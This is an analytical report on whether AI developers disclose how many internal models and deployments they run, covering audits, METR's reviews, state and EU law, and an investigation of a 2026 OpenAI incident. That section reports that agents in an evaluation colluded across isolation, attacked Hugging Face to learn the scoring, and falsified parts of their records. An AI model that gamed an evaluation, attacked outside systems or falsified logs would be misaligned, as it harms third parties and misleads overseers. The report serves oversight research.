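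System cards partly fill this gap, but not for models that a company retires without releasing. Charnock and colleagues propose a new report after any significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days, about as often as the quarterly summaries that some developers must send to regulators. They acknowledge that nobody has yet defined "significant change" well. One proposal they discuss is to update the report whenever something invalidates the previous safety case. They would also have developers report any new use in privileged work, even if the developer thinks the old safety case still covers the risk.

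### What developers told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, included three questions about internal deployment in its Winter 2025 survey. One was whether external safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. One company answered "before" and another "after". A third said it had completed all external tests of situational awareness, scheming and cyber-offence beforehand.

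The answers on required safety testing varied just as much. One company had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployments, while another required the same effort as for external ones. OpenAI referred to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, which requires extra safeguards during development for models that reach or are likely to reach "Critical" capability. It added that it had no models at that level. By August 2026 this answer was out of date for its newest models. Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of one, called Astra, after failing to rule out critical cyber capabilities.

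On safeguards, two companies said they restricted helpful-only models to staff with a legitimate research need, for a limited time. One of them also logged all inputs and outputs from internal use and kept them for at least 30 days. Such logs help with counting because a company can search them for deployments missing from its list. But none of the three questions was about how many internal deployments a company had.

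The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies, five of which answered its latest survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Only 3 of the survey's 34 questions concerned internal deployments. The institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after".

### Which proposed disclosures would reveal a denominator

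Charnock and colleagues offer more detailed questions, grouped under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They expect companies to object to many of these on confidentiality grounds. They generally suggest publishing a summary and giving sensitive details privately to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. The table lists six of the proposed disclosures, with an assessment of whether each would help a reader count systems.

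| Disclosure | Main objection | Reply | Would it reveal a denominator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How internal models relate to public ones | Could alert rivals to a new pretraining run | Tell auditors and regulators first, then publish after a short delay | Partly, if the answer covers every internal model |
| Share of internal inference that goes to internally deployed models | Exposes research strategy and may push rivals to speed up | Publish a normalised figure or share it under a confidentiality agreement | Partly, since it gives a share but no total |
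| Kinds of task | Exposes workflows and new uses | Publish broad categories | No, since "coding" could be one deployment or fifty |
| How long models work without human steering | May attract criticism or regulatory scrutiny | Publish a summary, though regulators may still object | No |
| Safeguards | Could help attackers or misaligned models evade them | Describe alignment training openly and keep details of monitoring private | No, unless the developer also lists deployments without them |
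| Who has access | May expose weak internal controls | Give approximate staff numbers | No, since it counts people |

The replies are most convincing when the danger lies in disclosing details, since a company can state that it monitors its coding agents without explaining how to evade the monitor. They are less convincing when an accurate answer would make the company look bad. Charnock and colleagues concede that private reporting can't stop a regulator from disliking what it learns, but they still think disclosure is in the developer's interest because the developer can then fix problems before they become serious incidents.

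The share of inference comes closest to a denominator, but calculating coverage also requires the share handled by the assessed models, which the proposed disclosure would not include. If internally deployed models handle 70% of a company's internal inference and the models assessed in its report handle 50%, the report covers 50/70, or about 71%, of the internally deployed models by inference.

Charnock and colleagues choose four priorities for companies unwilling to answer everything: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. The denominator of that proportion is the total number of pipeline changes. Answers to all four would not show how many internal models or deployments exist.

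Charnock and colleagues gave that total a lower priority, but their account of costs supports including it. They expect most of the expense to come at the start, when a developer has to build an inventory of its internally deployed models and resolve any inconsistencies. A developer that has done this already knows how many such models it has, so reporting the number would take almost no extra work. The number would also reveal much less to a competitor than a description of each model would. If a company still considered the number too sensitive to publish, it could give it to a regulator and state publicly whether its report covers every model in the inventory.

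## Finding the scope of outside audits and investigations

An outside reviewer can repeat a developer's tests, try attacks that the developer didn't think of, read internal documents and question staff. This can catch mistakes that readers of a published report would probably miss, such as Anthropic's February miscount of a staff survey. But the reviewer usually begins with the company's own list of systems, and testing those systems can't reveal one that is missing from the list. To find a missing system, the reviewer has to start from other evidence, such as records of what the company's chips were running, and check whether the systems found there are on the list.

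Anyone citing an outside review should therefore ask a few questions beyond the eight that apply to a developer's own documents:

1. Who compiled the list of systems, and what could the reviewer check it against?
2. Who chose the dates and topics, and what did they leave out?
3. Could the company withdraw, veto the review or redact it, and would readers know if it had?
4. Did the reviewer look for systems missing from the list?

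### The case for auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues describe four common forms of abstraction error, the mistake of judging a whole organisation by one component. The one they call "portfolio blindness" is closest to the denominator problem. Besides its main product, a developer usually has research models, checkpoints saved during training, previews for business partners, fine-tunes for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor may correctly find that the main product is well controlled but miss a much riskier system elsewhere, so the finding would mislead anyone who applied it to the whole company.

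An auditor may also test a model with different filters, tools and instructions from the ones customers use, which Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift". Safe components can combine into an unsafe system, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat enables harm once other software chains many of its actions together. Good security around a public product is little help if thieves can steal the stored weights and run them without the product's safeguards.

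Brundage and colleagues conclude that the company as a whole should be the main unit of an audit. They want lead auditors to combine evidence about models and systems, about computing hardware and how the company allocates it, and about governance, including who makes decisions and how. The hardware evidence matters most for counting a company's models, because a model left off a list still has to run on chips somewhere. If a company can't explain how it used its computing power, it may have lost track of its own activities or be misleading the auditor.

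The main objections to whole-company audits are cost and difficulty, and Brundage and colleagues accept that a company-wide view is hard to achieve. A broader remit also doesn't give auditors a complete list of the company's systems. If an auditor claims to assess "the company" but sees only the systems it declared, the claim has a very large denominator and unknown coverage. This could mislead readers more than an audit openly limited to one product. Auditors assessing a whole company therefore also need evidence that the company didn't select.

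### What each assurance level could show about unlisted systems

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. The table's last column applies the description of each level to the claim "there are no other systems".

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still assumes | Could it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
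| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with the ability to query several versions of a system and some internal information about it | The company's statements are largely true | No |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least months, with partial access to the systems' internals, samples of training logs, compute allocation records, safety cases and staff interviews | The sampled areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | No |
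| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models, detailed compute accounting and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Partly, for training runs above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Nobody has found an unknown way to evade the checks | Very nearly |

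An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing gave no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Any statement about the company's processes applies only to how the company used them for that system. The auditor may have a written statement from the company that it has no other systems, but can do little more than report it.

AAL-2 is a considerable improvement because the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. For example, the auditor can compare the statistical signatures of two models to confirm that the one under test is the one customers use. This shows that an entry on the list matches a real system, but not that every real system has an entry. Brundage and colleagues say an AAL-2 audit cannot detect undisclosed training runs or "shadow" systems, among other things. The compute allocation records might still expose one by accident if they contain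 a large block of computing that nobody can explain. Records with no unexplained computing prove little if the company prepared them itself.

At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope by default. The sample conclusion for this level includes the statement that "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold", but the threshold limits this statement considerably. The example developer's 25 sets of weights all derive from one pretraining run. With a threshold close to the size of that run, compute accounting would detect a second pretraining run but could miss every fine-tune. Visibility in the sample conclusion also extends only to "major" deployments, which might exclude a little-used deployment that edits training code.

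AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can. Its methods include chips that provide cryptographic evidence of what they ran, unannounced inspections, and rewards for whistleblowers who report unaccounted-for computing. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-4 audit to detect even fairly small hidden training runs and inference jobs. If the company had moved weights to a customer's own data centre, the audit would presumably need to include checks there too.

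In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was yet technically or organisationally feasible. With prompt investment, they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They estimated very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. For now, they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Even if a company followed both recommendations, outsiders could still be unable to rule out the existence of systems it had not listed.

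### METR's assessment of four companies

METR took a whole-company approach in its *Frontier Risk Report* on rogue deployments. From February 16 to March 16, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, got each company's approval for the non-public information it could disclose, and then wrote the public report. The companies could not veto the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response.

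However, any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved its information for release. Suppose six companies join on these terms, and two withdraw after reading unflattering private reports. The public report would cover four companies, with no sign that the two worst were missing. The terms allowed this whether or not any company did so in 2026. Readers can therefore learn from the four names which companies stayed to the end, but not how many began.

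Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. For instance, a company could have removed the number of its internal models, and METR might reasonably have decided that the number didn't affect its conclusions about rogue deployments. A missing count therefore doesn't show that METR never saw one.

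METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR depends on good relationships with the companies, and it said that this affected both the pilot's terms and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. These disclosures help readers judge the report, but they don't undermine its conclusion that small rogue deployments were plausible. To reach that conclusion, METR needed evidence about the systems it saw rather than a full list of systems.

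### What changed between spring and autumn

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. On its web page METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, the list of past exercises has a second entry, dated August to October 2026. The dates match METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which differed from the spring exercise in most respects:

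| | February to March | August to October |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Main question | Could internal agents start a rogue deployment? | Is AI speeding up the company's research? |
| Internal models | Access to the most capable ones | Test scores, without unrestricted access to the models |
| Other evidence | Information on capabilities, internal use, monitoring and the pace of progress | Training data and compute figures, staffing data, forecasts and about 15 interviews |
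| Company's control | Could redact non-public information or leave silently | Could redact non-public information |
| Notice of redactions | When METR judged them highly relevant | METR could disclose that they had occurred and whether its findings depended on them |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's autumn study began on August 12 and ended on October 29, and that the team working at Anthropic was the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of its access as "unprecedented", including data on each main kind of training and forecasts for a future model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did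 not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

By length and type of evidence, this work was closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1, although METR did not set out to audit Anthropic's safety practices. The training compute figures might have helped with a count, but METR instead used them to test whether faster growth in compute explained Anthropic's faster progress, and was confident that it did not. To look for undeclared training, METR would have had to compare the declared runs with all the computation Anthropic's chips could have done.

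The study also shows how unlisted models can affect a conclusion. Mowshowitz writes that someone using only public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models made that argument hard to defend. Including the newest ones raised the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate. That increase is small compared with the uncertainty, as Bot Mutiny gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the higher figure. But outsiders could not have made the correction without data on models they couldn't use.

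On October 15, two weeks before the study ended, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It wants outside evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. This would be a large improvement on a review like that of Jurkovic and colleagues, who worked only from Anthropic's risk report. But an evaluator with that understanding could still miss whatever the company had missed. Given the same information as Anthropic's risk assessors, an evaluator would probably have overlooked the switched-off filters on contractor traffic, as the assessors did.

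### The investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

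OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, a total of 18 days. Almost all the transcripts the investigators reviewed came from July 7 or later, so they had detailed evidence for the last 7 days. The first 11 days, which included some precursor activity, received only a brief discussion.

Several matters were outside the agreed scope:

- earlier incidents during training
- a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure
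- the way OpenAI conducted its own investigation
- the changes OpenAI planned to make afterwards
- the accuracy of OpenAI's own report and of its talk about the incident at Black Hat, a security conference

The investigation excluded the earlier training incidents, which were possible warning signs, so readers lack much of what they need to judge whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack. It could not establish how many incidents there were, which models they involved, or whether OpenAI responded adequately. It also excluded the later compromise, so it could not show whether the attack was isolated or one of a series. OpenAI had discussed both the incidents and the compromise in its Black Hat talk, so it wasn't hiding their existence, but outsiders have only the company's account of them.

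Even within the agreed scope, getting complete data took several attempts. The investigators planned a single visit, from July 29 to 31. They returned on August 5 and 6 to clarify how OpenAI had assembled the data, and on August 15 and 16 to work with a fuller set of transcripts, because their second private report had pointed out gaps. An outsider's request can also lead a company to discover a gap in its own records, as happened when Anthropic found its overlooked transcripts while preparing material for METR.

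The final set had about 1,300 transcripts, each from one agent run, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, the transcripts cover at most 6.5% of the runs. The investigators wanted the agents that had communicated with one another, not a random sample, so the low coverage is less of a concern. Wijk and colleagues say their data missed only a small fraction of the activity related to the attack. The transcripts are much weaker evidence about what the remaining agents were doing.

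In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record on a small scale. This matters to any company that counts its agent runs or searches logs for rogue deployments. There was also so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable".

OpenAI could redact non-public information, except for the broad scope and terms of the work. The private version of the report included more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text. The public report discloses that at least one internal model took part, but it identifies the model only as "highly-persistent" and doesn't include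 the number of such models OpenAI has.

### Whether limited scope is defensible

The usual defence of these arrangements is that outsiders get access only if a company agrees, and that some evidence is better than none. Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this influenced some of their editing decisions. Another argument for a narrow scope is speed. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of an incident could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

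The defence works well for findings that something happened. Once investigators have shown that 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, nothing in the unseen transcripts can make that untrue. However, a single unseen case could overturn a finding that something did not happen, or that no other system exists. Limited scope therefore does little to weaken the main findings about OpenAI's incident, but it would prevent investigators from establishing that the incident was the only one.

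Speed is a good reason for a narrow first investigation, provided a wider one follows. METR says a full investigation should trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs if possible, and test whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. The August investigation excluded both earlier training incidents and planned fixes, and was not meant to be the final account.

The argument from consent is harder to assess, because nobody outside the negotiations knows which terms a company would have refused. METR might not have persuaded four competitors to join a pilot without letting them leave unannounced. But an evaluator can sometimes get both access and the right to disclose its limits. In the autumn METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and still received extensive data. An evaluator could also ask to publish the number of companies that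 joined, or the number of internal models it didn't examine. Either figure would reveal very little about how a company builds its models.

The need for a company's consent also affects which evidence becomes public, because a company that expects bad results can refuse a review or steer it towards its safest systems. Readers can still learn something from a narrow review if they allow for this. Otherwise they may end up worse informed than before, because they replace an "unknown" with a favourable result from systems the company picked.

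One of the OpenAI investigators has questioned whether verification should be the main goal. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues in a personal capacity that companies' claims about losing control of AI are currently too vague to verify or disprove. She would rather have outsiders investigate important questions as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that others can reach their own conclusions. This would let readers judge evaluators as well as companies.

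Her argument is persuasive for broad claims about risk, where people disagree even about what to measure, but weaker for a list of systems. Once a company has defined what it is counting, "these 60 deployments are all we have" is a precise claim, and one undeclared deployment would disprove it. Finding that deployment is difficult because an evaluator who works by consent cannot compel the company to hand over the records that might reveal it.

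## What developers are legally required to declare

Unlike an outside evaluator, a legislature can compel a company to disclose information. Three sets of disclosure rules cover risks from the models that large AI developers use internally, but none requires a developer to list its internal deployments. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and companies can sign a Code of Practice that details one way to comply.

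The comparison below uses the enacted Californian text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and the final New York text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The European column mainly follows Kwon and Casper's analysis of the rules as of January 2026.

| Question | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, starts January 1, 2027 | Yes |
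| Who must identify themselves? | Nobody | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million | Providers of models that reach the compute level for "systemic risk" |
| Which models are covered? | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if connected to New York | General-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk |
| Does internal use count? | Yes for risk frameworks and confidential summaries, no for public model reports | As in California | Probably, when a company puts a system into service for its own use |
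| What triggers an update? | A new or substantially modified release, plus a summary every three months or on the developer's own schedule | As in California, but the state must agree to a different schedule | A change that materially undermines the earlier safety justification |
| Who sees the declaration? | The public sees frameworks and model reports, and the state's emergency office sees internal-use summaries | As in California, but summaries go to a financial services office, which also publishes a list of developers | Mainly regulators |
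| Who can check it? | Nobody routinely, though the attorney general can sue | As in California | Regulators, if they know what to request |

Illinois also has a framework inspired by California's SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement that law (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it.

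### Which companies and models the state laws cover

California and New York both define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. A general-purpose model that used 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations in pretraining and 0.2 × 10²⁶ in later training is therefore a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶.

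If the example developer's pretraining run exceeded the threshold, every set of weights it made by training that model further would also be a frontier model, because the compute from the original run counts toward each one's total. A distilled model might not qualify, because a small model that learns from a large one's outputs may need far fewer than 10²⁶ operations of its own, and the definition doesn't mention the compute used to train the large model.

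Most duties concerning internal use apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. This threshold reasonably spares small companies, but it can also exempt a well-funded company that sells nothing. Suppose a laboratory raises $5 billion from investors, trains a model with 10²⁷ operations and uses it only to build the next model. Investment is not revenue, so the laboratory is not a large developer unless its affiliates have enough revenue. California would not require it to produce a risk framework or internal-use summaries, and it would not have to publish a model report because it never releases a model. It would still have to report the most serious incidents.

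SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after, any changes to these definitions needed to keep up with the technology. The department must consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a company or model is covered. Revenue is easier to verify than training compute, but a worse guide to what a company has built.

### Deployment and internal use in California and New York

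Under both state laws, "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report. A model that only staff use doesn't trigger the requirement.

Giving outsiders a model mainly so they can develop or evaluate it doesn't legally count as deployment. This excludes METR's pre-release tests, and probably also the access given to Anthropic's 50,000 feedback contractors, if its main purpose was to improve the models. A model can therefore have tens of thousands of outside users without being legally deployed. The laws also don't define "third party", so it is unclear whether the term includes a sister company. That could matter for a developer such as Google DeepMind, which belongs to a much larger corporate group.

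The laws also cover internal use in two other ways. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also send the state a confidential summary of "any assessment" of that risk, normally every three months.

In their frameworks, developers have to describe how they review their safety assessments before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", but Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to the length of use, the amount of computation, or how much the company relies on the results. A test based on volume could leave out the example developer's 12 deployments that can change training code, while a test based on reliance would probably include them.

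The rule on quarterly summaries doesn't include the word "extensively", so light internal use isn't automatically excluded. But the developer only has to summarise the assessments it has made. If it has assessed one of its 25 internal models, it can send a truthful summary about that one, and the rule doesn't require it to report how many others exist.

Maheshwari and colleagues wrote their guide so that one internal-use report could satisfy California, New York and the EU. They advise developers to concentrate on their most capable or riskiest internal model. If a developer does this, an official could receive a thorough report every quarter without learning how many models the developer chose from.

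Developers also decide for themselves when a model has changed enough to need a new public report. The framework has to explain how they decide, but the states set no minimum standard. A developer that judged each small change separately could therefore change a model substantially over time without publishing a new report, and still comply with the disclosure rules.

### New York's register of developers

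New York has gone further than California by requiring large developers to register. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. From January, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York.

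The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists the contents of that statement. A company must give its names, its main address and its New York offices, its major owners, and three contacts. The example developer would give the same information whether it had one internal deployment or 50. It would renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changed owners or the reported details changed materially. A new internal model wouldn't require an update because it changes none of those details.

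The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, which will give the public a partial count of companies but not of their systems. The list is still useful because officials will have a named person to ask about systems.

The register could become more informative without a new law. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office has the power to make rules. It hasn't written them yet, but it might ask each company how many frontier models it operates, or which ones do privileged work inside the company. A developer could object that the legislature listed the required contents and didn't include an inventory.

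The penalty for failing to file, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 over a full year, or about 0.07% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The office may add this to other penalties, but on its own it would hardly deter a large company.

New York's office also has more freedom to publish what it learns. New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) requires an annual report, starting in January 2028, that includes anonymised information about incidents and anything else the office considers relevant to frontier model safety. The report could include the total number of internal models, if the office had collected it. California's emergency office must also publish an annual report, but the law requires that report to cover only incidents.

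### How European law reaches internal use

The EU's AI Act covers AI systems that a company "puts into service", including those it supplies "for own use". Kwon and Casper interpret this as covering a system that a company deploys to its own staff in the EU. It is less clear whether the Act covers the model inside that system, because the Act's main scope provision mentions general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market.

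Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a provider's own model "should be considered to be placed on the market" if the provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools and connections to do most internal work, so Kwon and Casper expect this to bring most internally deployed models within the Act. The recital exempts some purely internal processes, but not models with systemic risk, meaning the potential for very large-scale harm. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves, and nobody has yet tested this interpretation.

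The Act has exemptions for research, which companies might hope to rely on. One covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. Kwon and Casper argue that this means before any deployment, so the exemption shouldn't cover a system that staff already rely on. Another covers systems built and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development, such as a model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it. On Kwon and Casper's reading, an agent that speeds up the development of a commercial model would not qualify, because its work contributes to a product.

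Signatories to the Code of Practice are expected to assess risks throughout a model's life, but the most detailed document, the Model Report, is tied to placing a model on the market. For models used only internally, Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators mainly receive a company's general safety framework, a "high-level description" of its processes. This fits poorly with their reading of Recital 97, because if internal service counts as placing a model on the market, a Model Report should be due as well. Until regulators or courts settle the point, a reader can't assume that European officials have detailed reports on a company's internal models.

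Under Article 52 of the Act, as passed in 2024, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model reaches the compute level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. That level was 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission must publish a list of such models. The list is the closest that any of the three regimes comes to a denominator, but the Commission counts by pretraining run, so the example developer's 25 sets of weights and 60 deployments would make a single entry.

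### Why an authority has to know about a system first

Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses in these rules into three gaps. First, the rules are unclear about which internal uses they cover. Second, they provide for assessment at fixed points, or when the developer decides a change is material, but internal systems may change daily. Third, regulators depend on developers to tell them which systems exist. This third gap makes the other two hard to fix, because officials can't dispute whether a system is covered or has changed if they don't know it exists.

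To enforce a law, an authority normally establishes that the law covers an activity, then compels the company to provide information, assesses compliance and penalises violations. With internal systems, the first step depends on facts such as how much compute a model used and what it does, but the authority can compel the company to disclose those facts only after completing that step. Kwon and Casper call this a circular problem.

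The federal bill would give officials strong powers but wouldn't remove the circularity. The Department of Energy could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, which is much more than California or New York will receive, but officials would have to know which company to ask. The bill would also prohibit developers that don't comply from deploying a model, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could use a powerful model internally for years in breach of the law, and officials might learn of it only through a whistleblower or an eventual release.

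New York requires developers to register, which lets officials know whom to ask but not which systems to ask about. To provide that information, a law would have to require developers to declare each system above some threshold without being asked. Even then, officials would need other evidence to detect a false or incomplete declaration.

### The August 2026 hearing on OpenAI's incident

Incident reports can alert the authorities to an undeclared system, since both states' reporting forms ask whether an incident involved internal use, but only after a serious enough incident has occurred. On August 10, 2026, the California State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under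 SB 53, according to the San Francisco news outlet Mission Local.

That threshold is high. SB 53 requires a report within 15 days of discovery if any of the following has occurred:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage
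- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The attack on Hugging Face doesn't appear to meet any of the first three criteria. Deception is more debatable, because investigators found that some agents had falsified parts of their records. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing hacking ability. To qualify, the agents' conduct would still have had to show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, but the text allows other readings.

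A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair reason to have a threshold, since an office that received every minor report might overlook the important ones. But on the office's reading, the state had no right to a report even on an attack this large. Officials, like everyone else, relied on what OpenAI and its invited investigators chose to publish.

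The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework, but not whether it has sent its quarterly summaries or whether those are accurate, because the summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. The emergency office would know who had filed, but SB 53 gives it no independent way to verify the contents.

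### False statements and whistleblowers

Both states prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The ban isn't limited to official filings, so it should also apply to a blog post or a voluntary risk report. A company could be breaking the law if it stated that it had assessed every internally deployed model for catastrophic risk while knowingly leaving one out.

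A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was also reasonable in the circumstances. A company that lost track of a model might therefore escape liability, depending on how carefully it had looked. It could easily defend an honest mistake if it had kept a good inventory, but if it had never made one, it would find it harder to show that a claim of completeness was reasonable.

In California, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring the case. Smaller frontier developers are subject to the ban on false statements but not to this penalty. New York will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year, and the share would be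 much smaller for the leading developers.

These rules give companies a reason to be vague. A company that falsely claims "We have assessed all our internal models" could be penalized, but one that describes the models it assessed without mentioning the total takes little risk. Published frameworks have the same problem. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a promise in it to keep a complete register of deployments would be enforceable, but no rule requires the developer to make that promise. A reader who wants to know the denominator should ask for an explicit statement, and can give it somewhat more weight because false statements are banned.

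Employees may be the only people who can contradict a false statement about internal systems. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" for reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

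If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to the retaliation against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for disclosures and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

SB 53's whistleblower protection suits reports of danger better than reports of missing systems. The person who notices an unlisted model may be an infrastructure engineer who sees an unfamiliar job on a computing cluster. That engineer is probably not a covered employee, although California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff who report violations. SB 53 doesn't require a list of models, so leaving one off isn't a violation in itself. The engineer would need evidence of a violation, such as a false public statement. Kwon and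 Casper note that New York's law has no equivalent protection.

### The case for narrow duties

One reason legislators asked for so little is the burden on developers. If the example developer had to notify an authority whenever it changed one of its 50 internal deployments, and each changed once per working day, it would file about 12,500 notices a year. Few officials could read them all, and engineers might avoid useful safety fixes because of the paperwork. This is a strong objection to reporting every change, but a much weaker one to a quarterly list, which would require four filings a year.

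Confidentiality is a more serious concern. Kwon and Casper accept that companies have legitimate trade secrets and that information given to a government can leak through security breaches or transparency laws. A register of each company's best unreleased models and where they ran would be valuable to rivals and foreign intelligence services. But banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already share sensitive information with regulators under legal protection, and California has a confidential channel for AI developers.

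Researchers also need freedom to experiment, and they may create dozens of variants in a week, most of which never do any real work. A law that defined deployment too broadly would cover these variants and could discourage useful experiments, including safety research that deliberately produces badly behaved models. Legislators could largely avoid this by setting a threshold of use or permission, and by requiring developers to notify the state rather than ask for approval. But research and operational use overlap. A model that helps to design its successor is both part of an experiment and a working tool, so a developer could describe it as whichever carried fewer duties.

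Ziosi and colleagues describe a broader dilemma. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting leaves the public exposed. They present SB 53 as a response because it lets companies design their own safeguards and is meant to produce evidence for later laws. The dilemma is a reason to be cautious about prescribing particular tests or safeguards, but a weaker reason not to count AI systems. Officials need to know roughly what exists before they can judge whether stricter rules are necessary.

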